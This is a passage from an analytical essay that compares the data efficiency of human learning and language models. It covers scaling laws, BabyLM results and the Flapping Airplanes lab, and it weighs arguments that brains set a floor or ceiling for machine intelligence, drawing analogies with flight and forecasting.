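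Patel also points out that evolution cannot explain why models need so much data for later skills. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but a model that has already read trillions of tokens still needs large numbers of expert examples. The LessWrong post replies that such a model can often use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. This is fast learning, but it lasts only while the manual is in the text the model is working from, because the model's parameters don't change. The ability also takes a lot of data to acquire. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the circuits behind it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 12 times Patel's figure for a whole childhood.

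### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words describe. The LessWrong post estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds that the child is awake by the age of 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

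Patel allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for the senses, thousands of times less than the post's figure. The estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to count what the eyes take in. A room looks almost the same from one second to the next, so most of those bits repeat what the child has just seen.

Patel and Byrnes answer the objection by pointing to people who are born blind. Byrnes says they are just as intelligent as sighted people, even though sight supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data. This is good evidence that the quantity of sensory data does not explain human learning, but it doesn't restore the original gap. If the eyes supply 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits and everything else up to 1% as much, a blind child could still receive the equivalent of 6 trillion tokens. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens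 of language. He cites no study, and the claim may not hold for a child whose family signs all day.

Comparing people and models is also difficult because a leading model learns far more subjects and languages than any person does. Suppose a model trained on 100,000 times as much data as one person receives. If it learned as much as 1,000 people with no knowledge in common, it would have used only 100 times as much data for each person's worth of knowledge. Nobody has measured how many people's worth of knowledge a model actually learns. Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model on only as many words as a child encounters and testing it on things that children learn.

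### The argument that the gap dissolves

The LessWrong post concludes that most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison between people and machines. Driving is its best example. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles without a driver. At 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours, or 330,000 times the teenager's practice. But the teenager has also spent about 93,000 waking hours over 16 years learning how objects and people move. Counting those hours cuts the ratio to about 70.

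Patel says the gap is still at least three or four orders of magnitude when those years are included. That is about right for Tesla, whose customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system, but too high for Waymo's road miles. Neither mileage exactly measures training data, since companies don't train on every mile and also use simulations.

In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and platforms no longer looked like what they were. People finished the original in under two minutes but needed over 20 when the main visual cues were hidden, which shows how much they relied on what they already knew. Hiding the cues had little effect on a learning program that had never used most of them.

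The post attributes part of the remaining gap to a method that language models barely use, in which a program learns a model of its surroundings and then practises inside it, as a person might rehearse a conversation. EfficientZero V2 used this method and, with two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, beat the human score on 15. It failed badly on games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on Private Eye, where the human score was about 70,000.

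Byrnes accepts that comparing 20 or 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, but he argues that no known method would match people in a fair comparison either. If a known general learning method could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, he thinks companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they did. The post, by contrast, forecasts a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

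The fair count makes the gap smaller and less mysterious, but "dissolves" is too strong, because explaining why people need little data does not give a machine the same ability. In terms of the floor claim, the brain proves that a learner can manage on this much data, though no machine has yet done so across the same range of skills.

People also disagree about what the gap implies. Byrnes thinks better algorithms have yet to be found, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could eventually train a human-level AI from scratch. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks nobody knows how to close the gap and takes this as a sign that AGI is not near. The two views are compatible, since an algorithm can be possible but hard to find. The LessWrong post disputes both views and predicts that most improvements in data efficiency will require more computing.

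### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from the same data. Patel likens the brain's 100 trillion synapses to parameters and puts leading models at about 5 trillion, so perhaps models only need to grow. The Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, offers a way to check. It predicts a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training:

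L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the extra loss from too little data.

Training takes computing roughly in proportion to N × D. On a fixed budget, the best split is the point where 1% more parameters and 1% less data would leave the loss unchanged, which happens when

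αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At that point the shortage of parameters adds β/α times as much loss as the shortage of data. With unlimited parameters the middle term vanishes, so the data can shrink from D to D′ until the last term is as large as both terms were before:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β,

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the data needed falls by a factor of 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which reduce the factor to about 7. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the law to their own models and got 0.283 and 0.435, which again give a factor of about 8.5.

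Even infinitely large models would need about an eighth as much data as today's models, which would shrink the gap with people only from 74,000–200,000 times to about 9,000–24,000 times. A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be 20 times the size Patel gives for today's models, and it would reach the same loss with about 4.5 times less data.

The factor of 8.5 depends on starting from the best split between parameters and data. Companies often train small models on far more data than that because smaller models are cheaper to run, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes. Such a model may see 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20. It is mainly short of parameters, so making it infinitely large would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 140. This matters for cars because the LessWrong post calculates that Tesla's onboard computer has room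 for at most 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. For the largest language models, 8.5 is a better guide, since 5 trillion parameters at 20 tokens each would need 100 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range.

Qin and colleagues point out that the law also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text, which the model reads only once. When text is scarce, the law can overstate the benefit of a larger model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used standard methods to train models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model had overfitted, meaning it had learned chance patterns in its training text that did not carry over to new text.

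The law can overestimate the loss from other training methods. When Kim and colleagues corrected the overfitting, the loss due to limited size shrank with an exponent of 1.02 instead of Chinchilla's 0.34. Even with unlimited parameters, a large loss would have remained that only more data or another method could reduce. The calculation supports the claim that making present models larger will not close the gap if companies train them in the same way. That claim is narrower than Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve, because the calculation can't show what a different way of learning would achieve.

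### Models with a child's allowance of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has tested how well language models learn from roughly as much language as a child encounters. Its main track allows 100 million words of text and a smaller one allows 10 million. Since 2025, models have also been limited to about ten passes through the text, because children don't hear the same sentence hundreds of times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains how limiting text differs from limiting exposure: reading a thousand-word article ten times uses only 1,000 words of text but counts as 10,000 words of exposure.

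The models do best at grammar. In a test called BLiMP, a model sees two nearly identical sentences and should assign the higher probability to the grammatical one. Charpentier and colleagues report that in 2025 some models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, a set of tasks that require understanding and inference, every model did worse than people. Scores on a test of basic world knowledge were all below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. In another paper at the same workshop, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

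The best 2025 entry in the main track scored 58.4 on the language tasks, below the previous year's winner at 63.0. Only seven models entered that track, so the lower score may reflect the small field more than a limit on progress.

The fourth competition, in 2026, adds Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on the leaderboard on 6 May, before the competition closed, was 80.75%, from a model in the main track. The paper's French model scored 85.97% on a French test, but the tests differ, so the higher score doesn't show that French is easier to learn or that the model is better.

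Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who helped to organise BabyLM, conclude from its first year that models can learn robust features of language from a human-scale amount of text, though not in the way children do. For grammar, then, models come close to needing as little data as children. Meaning is much harder to learn from so few words, and children can also learn it by seeing and handling things.

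Adding pictures has not yet helped. The organisers' own models that trained partly on captioned images scored 54.7 and 55.8 on the language tasks in 2025, well below the best text-only model. This is weak evidence against the importance of the senses, because a captioned still picture is a poor substitute for handling a real object. The organisers also suspect that the image format they provided held the models back.

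### Fixed data and unlimited computing

Companies have had little reason to train models on less text while they could collect more. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while the computing used for training grows fourfold. They therefore asked how well a model could perform if it were trained on 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's estimate for a person, with as much computing as it could use.

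*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites earlier work in which training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on the same amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly. Qin and colleagues tested models of up to 600 million parameters and found that the larger ones benefited less from repetition. They estimate that the four-pass rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters that have as much text as the Chinchilla scaling law recommends.

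Kim and colleagues used two old techniques to improve on simply repeating the training data. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero during training, which makes a model less likely to memorise accidental patterns in the data. The best weight decay setting was up to 30 times stronger than usual. Ensembling trains several models separately and averages their predictions, so their individual mistakes partly cancel.

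| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving over the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensembles, unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

A loss of 3.75 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 43 equally likely tokens, while a loss of 3.17 corresponds to 24. The two lower losses are extrapolations, since nobody can train an infinite model. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less data than the standard method. The savings held at every dataset size they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is still far smaller than a leading model's training set.

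They got a larger data saving when they gave an existing model more training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving. Part of the saving came from better settings and repeated passes over the data. The starting model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text.

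Another approach is to have a model rewrite the training text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) added up to 32 rewritten versions of each document. This reduced the data needed by a factor of 1.48, or 1.80 when the additions were explanations inserted to link the parts of a document. But Llama 3.1, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens, wrote the additions. The paper gives reasons to think that the gain does not come simply from what Llama had already learned, although the researchers did not train a generator on the original text alone.

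Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method the LessWrong post describes, comes closer to that test. Its generator learns from the same collection of text as the final model, although a separate model finds the related documents. On question-answering tests, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought.

These savings are useful to a company that is running out of text, but even a 17.5-fold saving is small compared with a gap of tens of thousands of times. Byrnes also doubts that they should count in a comparison with people. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing itself, used about 40 million games. If later methods could replace nearly all of them with imagined games, Byrnes would still count those as part of the program's experience, since a person playing chess in his head isn't taking in much else.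 By that standard, a model trained on rewritten text needs less text from people but no less experience.

### Where data efficiency matters

A company can afford wasteful training if the finished model does enough work. Suppose that collecting the data and training a model for a task costs F, that a person charges w each time and that running the model costs c. Automation pays after n uses if

n > F / (w − c).

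If F is $5 million, w is $60 and c is $10, the model has to do the task 100,000 times to break even. Accountants and programmers repeat many tasks far more often than that, and one training run can serve millions of copies of the model. Patel argues that AI companies' revenues already show how valuable this is. The LessWrong post similarly argues that a model could remain 100 times less data-efficient than people and still take over a great many jobs.

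A rare task, one that comes up 500 times a year, might never repay the $5 million. Sometimes there also isn't enough data to buy. A disease with only 200 known patients, for example, won't have a million case histories. A model may still do well by applying what it learned elsewhere, but when that fails, it needs to learn from a few cases, as a good doctor can. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve such problems every day, and he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

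Robots lack data for a different reason, which is that there is no equivalent of the web for hand movements. Patel says that companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations without producing a robot that can do complex, open-ended work, and that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. He cites no study for either claim. If both are true, robots are limited by controllers that learn more slowly than human operators, rather than by their arms.

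Learning on the job is the hardest case to solve by spending more on training. What a new employee learns in her first month is often true only of one office, such as which supplier delivers late or which form the director never reads. Each of these facts appears in few examples and is useless to the developer's other customers. A model can keep simple facts in notes and follow a project's written conventions within a session. Skills that improve with practice are harder to write down, so the model itself would have to learn them from a few experiences.

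AI companies may not have to solve data efficiency themselves. Patel says they plan to automate AI research first and leave the problem to the automated researchers, while the start-up Flapping Airplanes is working on it directly. The companies' plan requires models that still learn slowly to find a method nobody has written down. The models would also have to learn from relatively few results, because research ideas are harder to check than proofs and each large experiment takes time and money.

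## The argument that the brain is only a starting point

Flapping Airplanes, an AI research laboratory in San Francisco, is trying to build models that learn from far less data than today's. Its founders, Aidan Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector, told TechCrunch in February 2026 that they see the brain as "the floor, not the ceiling". They take the brain as proof that there are good ways of learning besides the one behind language models. They also point out that the brain works under severe constraints, since a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire and a computer can do an enormous number of operations in that time. They therefore expect that some method much better than the brain's exists, and they don't intend to copy the brain closely. They compare existing models to airliners and say they want to borrow something from birds without building one. Cahn, in *Partnering With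 Flapping Airplanes*, an investor's account, likewise calls the name a nod to a more biological idea of machine intelligence.

The laboratory estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Not all published descriptions of the laboratory fit this range. startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, a directory entry, puts a person's total at "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood". If that means three billion, the largest training set with a public total, 40 trillion tokens, is only about 13,000 times as large. The laboratory's range requires a much lower count for people, such as Patel's 200 million, which would make the training set 200,000 times as large.

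In January 2026 the laboratory had 11 employees and raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). The founders said then that they would release some of their research soon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that they raised another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion. The company had no product, and it seems not to have published any result yet that shows a gain in data efficiency. In October the founders also described rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips to get more out of each one, which has little to do with brains. The valuation is not evidence for the idea, and a year without results is only weak evidence against it, since Cahn expects research of this kind to take five to ten years.

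### The argument in two steps

Written out in full, the reasoning behind the slogan has two steps, each with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Physical processes in the brain produce human intelligence.
2. Machines can carry out equivalent processes.
3. So machines with human-level intelligence are possible.
4. Evolution built the brain under limits that machines do not share.
5. Removing those limits allows improvement.
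6. So machines can exceed human intelligence.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a careful version of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He defends the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be a human-level AI. Emulating the brain means copying its internal workings closely enough to get the same behaviour. By "before long" he means within centuries. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters include wars, disasters and a decision not to build such an AI.

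Chalmers bases the second step more on how people will build the first human-level AI than on the brain's limits. He calls a method extendible if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce cleverer children. Writing programs and training networks probably are extendible, so whoever reaches the human level by such a method can improve the method to go further. Chalmers notes that emulation, the method in his first step, is not clearly extendible, because making an accurate emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original. A person could therefore accept the emulation argument and still doubt that emulation leads beyond the human level.

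### Whether the brain shows that human-level machines are possible

Few scientists dispute the first premise, because injuries, drugs and anaesthetics all change how people think by physically changing the brain. Someone can also have some doubts about the premise and still accept the argument. Chalmers is best known for arguing that physics alone does not explain consciousness, yet he accepts that machines could equal people, because his argument about machines concerns what a system can do, which is a separate question from whether it would feel anything.

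The second premise is easier to dispute. The mathematician Roger Penrose argues that human mathematicians do something no computer program can do, and that the brain must therefore use physics that a computer cannot calculate. Few neuroscientists or physicists agree. If he is right, an ordinary computer might never match a brain, but engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same physics. The premise covers machines of any kind, so his argument casts more doubt on whether language models can match a brain than on the existence proof.

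A machine with human-level intelligence would only have to behave as well as some person might, not predict what one particular person will do next. Part of Landgrebe and Smith's case against simulating a brain from the laws of physics is that a simulation that starts with slightly wrong measurements will soon drift away from the brain it was meant to copy. But a cup of coffee or a bad night's sleep also makes a brain drift away from what it would otherwise have done, and the person is still intelligent. Cells and synapses are noisy enough that the same brain would probably not behave identically twice.

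This makes the first conclusion hard to deny, but the conclusion is modest. People already produce human-level intelligence from ordinary matter by having children, but they do it without understanding how that intelligence works, and engineers would have to find their own method.

### Whether engineers could find it

Chalmers's second argument for the first step starts from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without foresight. Engineers can use trial and error too, but they can also plan, so they should be able to do the same in less time.

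*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examines a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one planet in 10²⁰. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve would still live on one of those planets and see that evolution had succeeded there. Our own evolution is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, because we could not have observed anything else.

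Other animals provide some evidence that avoids this problem. Crows and octopuses solve puzzles, and both lines separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, long before any common ancestor could have done this. Evolution seems to have produced this sort of intelligence several times on Earth, even though our existence required it only once. But the change from something like an ape to a person who can do algebra happened only once as far as anyone knows, and it could have been easy or a freak accident.

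Even if the final stretch was easy for evolution, the whole search took roughly 10¹⁴ times as much computing as Grok 4's training, by Cotra's evolution anchor. Engineers hope to need far less because they can aim at intelligence directly and already have networks that learn. That hope is reasonable, but it is based on the record of engineering rather than on measurements of the brain.

### Whether learning to be human-like is intractable

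In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues tried to show that machine learning offers no such shortcut. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they do not dispute the existence proof itself. But they argue that learning from data cannot feasibly produce a human-like system, and they conclude that any apparent success in the near future will be a decoy.

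Their argument uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. A problem is tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If the work grows like 2ⁿ, adding one to n doubles it, and the problem soon becomes too large for any conceivable computer to solve.

They give the learner generous conditions. It receives examples of situations paired with human behaviour and has to find a program of limited length. The program A need not be good. In a situation s, let B(s) be the set of behaviours that would pass as human and B the set of all behaviours. The program only has to satisfy

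P(A(s) is in B(s)) ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε,

where the fraction is the chance of success by picking a behaviour at random and ε is a small margin. If one reply in a thousand would pass as human, random choice succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the program has only to do noticeably better than that.

The proof supposes that some fast learning method can always do this and derives an unlikely consequence:

1. Take a collection of data of which we know one of two things: either some short program fits it perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance.
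2. Give the data to the supposed method and test the program it returns on fresh examples.
3. If the program beats chance, the data must be of the first kind. If it doesn't, the data must be of the second, because the method would otherwise have found something better.
4. The method can therefore tell the two kinds of data apart quickly.
5. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. Anyone who could do it quickly could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including timetabling and many kinds of code-breaking.

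Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method can do that, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the learning method cannot exist.

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), points out that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. Hirahara's theorem concerns a method that must work on every collection of data of the kinds in step 1, including those designed to be as hard as possible. A company training a language model only has to succeed on data about human behaviour, which may have regularities that make it much easier to learn. Guerzhoy argues that to repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that data with this property are hard to learn, and allow for each learning system's built-in biases, meaning the kinds of pattern it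 tends to find first.

This objection defeats the theorem as stated. The proof uses no facts about people, so if it worked, the same reasoning would show that no program could learn to recognise handwritten digits better than chance, yet networks have been doing so for decades. Similarly, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network of only three units is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every possible set of examples. Engineers went on to train networks with billions of parameters, because the examples they cared about were not the hardest ones.

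Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the easy cases. The existence of brains is only partial evidence that it is one. Children become competent adults in about 20 years, so a learner with the right biases can do this, but evolution supplied those biases, and finding them could be the intractable part. The theorem also does not cover emulation, or a program that learns by having its proofs checked and never has to resemble a person.

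### Whether the brain's limits held it back

The second step needs limits that machines escape. Bostrom gives a list of them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes these five:

| Feature | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | At most about 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
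| Size | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Copying | Each person has to learn from the beginning | A copy has all the skills of the original |
| Editing | Hard to change without harm | Engineers can change it, test it and undo the change |

The first row is the founders' point about the millisecond, and it suggests a ten-millionfold advantage. But the brain makes up for slow parts by using a great many at once. With 86 billion neurons, it could produce up to

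8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ pulses per second,

over 8,000 times as many as the cycles of a single 2-gigahertz circuit. Modern AI chips also work in parallel, but they have to reuse the same circuits over and over for work that a brain spreads across separate cells. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 35 words a second, only ten times as fast as a person talks.

Fast components help most when each step depends on the one before. A neuron that fires 200 times a second can take part in only about 100 successive steps in half a second, so whatever people do in that time, such as recognising a face, must need few steps in a row. Long calculations need many, and people are bad at them. Even then, thinking is seldom the only thing that takes time. If thinking makes up a fraction f of a job and a machine does it k times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

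1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

A scientist who spends 60% of her time thinking and 40% waiting for experiments would finish her work only 2.5 times faster if she thought a million times faster.

Running a mind faster also doesn't let it work out anything it couldn't work out at normal speed with unlimited time. Bostrom imagines an emulated person running 10,000 times faster than normal, who could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since five hours would give her 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. But in 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge had asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. If it would not, something other than speed separates people from dogs, and speeding up a person might not produce the next step up in intelligence.

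It is hard to tell from the rows on signals and size which limit mattered. If a signal has to cross the brain and return within 10 milliseconds, thick nerve fibres carrying signals at 120 metres a second would allow a brain 60 centimetres across, much larger than real brains. Thin fibres take up less space but often carry signals at only a few metres a second. At 5 metres a second, the brain could be only 2.5 centimetres across. Evolution had to trade speed against space, and a larger brain also needs more food and makes birth more dangerous.

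A larger brain does not always make an animal more intelligent, because it also matters what the extra neurons do. When Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the cells of an African elephant's brain in 2014, they found 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. Almost all were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex had 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex.

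Copying is a clearer gain, since the copies don't have to learn the skill again. After one machine has learned surgery, a thousand can perform it the next day. This directly increases the amount of work done, but not its quality. A thousand identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them would correct few. They would have to divide up the work or learn different things to know more than the original.

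Editing matters most for Chalmers's argument, because a method is extendible only if people can change the system and see whether it improves. They can train thousands of variants of a neural network and keep the best, although they cannot correct its beliefs line by line. An emulated brain would be harder to improve because its editors would not understand what they were changing, but they could restore it from a copy if an edit went wrong.

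A limit holds a system back only if it is the one that binds. Bostrom has a better reason for thinking that the human brain is far from the best possible, and it does not require identifying the binding limit. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, and our ancestors did not need to prove theorems to survive. People also began to build a technological civilisation about as soon, in evolutionary terms, as any species was able to. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to do this had also reached the highest possible level of intelligence. This makes some room above the human level very likely, but it does not show how much. The answer could differ between mathematics and judging other people's moods, which our ancestors did have to do well.

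### What flight adds to the argument

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses aircraft to argue that machines can match the brain without its refinements. He argues that living things are complicated partly because evolution had to meet demands that engineers can ignore. A bird, for example, has to grow from an egg, heal its own injuries and live on what it can catch. Once engines were powerful enough for their weight, a stiff wing and a propeller sufficed for flight, though someone who studied birds in 1900 might have concluded that flight required understanding all of a bird's complexity. Kokotajlo thinks computing power may do for AI what engine power did for flight, so he considers the brain's complexity and efficiency to be little evidence that human-level AI is far off.

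A formula shows how power can replace refinement. An aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio is the weight its wings hold up divided by the air resistance it has to overcome. Let q be this ratio multiplied by the share of the supplied energy that actually pushes the aircraft forward. Level flight in still air at speed v then needs, for each kilogram,

P/m = gv/q,

where g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 newtons per kilogram. A design with half the q can still fly if it has twice the power. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had a 12-horsepower engine, or about 26 watts per kilogram. At roughly 14 metres a second, that works out at a q of about 5. In 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew a clumsy, box-shaped aircraft in Paris with a 50-horsepower engine, as Kokotajlo's argument would lead one to expect.

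Samuel Langley's failure is evidence against the argument. His engine produced 52 horsepower and had nearly four times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights' engine, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had spent years building gliders, testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel and, above all, learning to control an aircraft in flight. Power was necessary, but somebody still had to find a design that could use it. Kokotajlo can fairly reply that once good engines existed, finding that design took a few years rather than centuries.

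The same q measures energy efficiency. AI Impacts compared animals with aircraft by mass times distance per unit of energy, which equals q/g in level flight. An airliner with a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into forward motion has a q of about 6.3 and scores about 0.64 kilogram-metres per joule. AI Impacts gives the albatross a score of about 2.2, which implies a q of nearly 22. Muscles waste about three-quarters of the energy they use, so an albatross powered by flapping alone would need a lift-to-drag ratio of nearly 90 to reach that score. Its real ratio is around 20, and it gets the rest of the energy from the wind, which the score does not count.

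This check also casts doubt on the score of 111.7 that AI Impacts gives the solar-powered Zephyr. That score would require a q of about 1,100, whereas the best gliders have lift-to-drag ratios of around 70. Either the calculation leaves out most of the energy that kept the aircraft up or it contains a mistake. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 30 and losses of 20%, the Zephyr would score about 2.4, roughly the same as the albatross. Its apparent fiftyfold lead is therefore not good evidence that aircraft have surpassed birds in energy efficiency. They have plainly surpassed birds in speed and load, where engineers could use as much fuel as they liked.

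### Where the comparison with flight fails

More computing has not yet made up for poor learning the way engine power made up for poor wings. Kim and colleagues estimated that even unlimited computing would reduce the data their models needed only about fivefold, while the gap is a factor of tens of thousands. Flapping Airplanes is working on this problem, so the brute-force part of the analogy does not suit its purposes.

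More computing might still help machines learn from less data, with a different method. Smith told TBPN that data-efficient models could be larger than today's, because the brain uses more computing on each token. Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s supports him. At that rate and 200 words a minute, a brain performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per spoken word, about a thousand times as many as a model with 100 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that this is why the brain learns from so little data, but if it is, a machine could also do more computing per word by drawing more power.

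Aircraft engineers also had a much clearer target than AI researchers do. An aircraft flies if it produces enough lift and stays under control, and the Wrights could measure the lift of a small wing in a wind tunnel before building a large one. AI researchers have tests for particular abilities but no agreed measure of intelligence as a whole, and they cannot always predict from a small model what a large one will be able to do.

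Birds and insects still outperform aircraft at some tasks. In 2022 a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs at most about as much as a bag of sugar, flew 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping to eat. The BIRD Lab at the University of California, Davis, says that aircraft designers still cannot reproduce many desirable features of bird flight. Its researchers study birds to find out which features are worth copying, much as Flapping Airplanes proposes to do with brains.

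Small flapping drones could be quieter than ordinary ones and better suited to tight spaces. *Droni come colibrì, l'IA impara le leggi del volo* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI, explains that they are hard to control because their flexible wings interact with swirling air. Researchers at Beihang University in Beijing have built one that turns a full circle in 0.18 seconds. They now propose building the physics of flight into the network that controls such drones, so that the drones can use gusts instead of only resisting them, but this system has not yet been tested.

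Engineers have only recently put flight controls on board insect-sized robots. Zewe (2026), in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*, describes a machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that can fly precisely without a laboratory's motion-tracking cameras. It weighs 1.29 grams and beats its wings 330 times a second, according to The Brighter Side's *MIT’s tiny flying robot carries onboard sensors and computing for flight stabilization*. Its power still comes through wires, and a person guided it when it landed on a sunflower. A honeybee, by contrast, weighs about a tenth of a gram, carries its own fuel, finds the flower and flies home. Engineers could already see from bees that such flight was possible before the Wrights first flew, 123 years ago.

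## Arguments that machines cannot go far beyond people

Anyone who thinks machines will never go far beyond people needs a reason why progress would stop near the human level. A task that machines haven't mastered yet, such as matching a honeybee, is not evidence of a ceiling. People have offered four main reasons: chance makes many tasks too unpredictable for a machine to do much better than a trained person, people can already understand anything that can be explained, intelligence is not a single scale on which a machine could rise above us, and each improvement is harder than the last. The claim that a model cannot exceed the human work it learned from is narrower, because it applies to only one way of training machines.

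### Tasks limited by chance

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term. For an event with a 70% chance, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected score is 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Without further information, even the most intelligent machine can expect to beat the 60% forecast by only 0.01, and it will score worse the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen. After about 340 independent questions like this one, its expected lead would be twice the standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold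 for statistical significance.

Chess leaves far more room above the best human players. It has no dice and no hidden pieces, and a player's small advantages add up over a game. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his best would score only about 2% of the points against the top program of 2020. The blogger Scott Alexander measures the gap in pawns in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. When computers first beat the human champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people ahead. Computers can now give away about 2.4 pawns.

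The limit on forecasting also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a set of events all look 70% likely, but closer research would divide them into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. The best expected score would then be 0.09 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.17 instead of 0.21. Some of the error that seemed due to chance was due to missing information, and a machine that reads more than people do could remove that part.

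### The prediction in "AI as Normal Technology"

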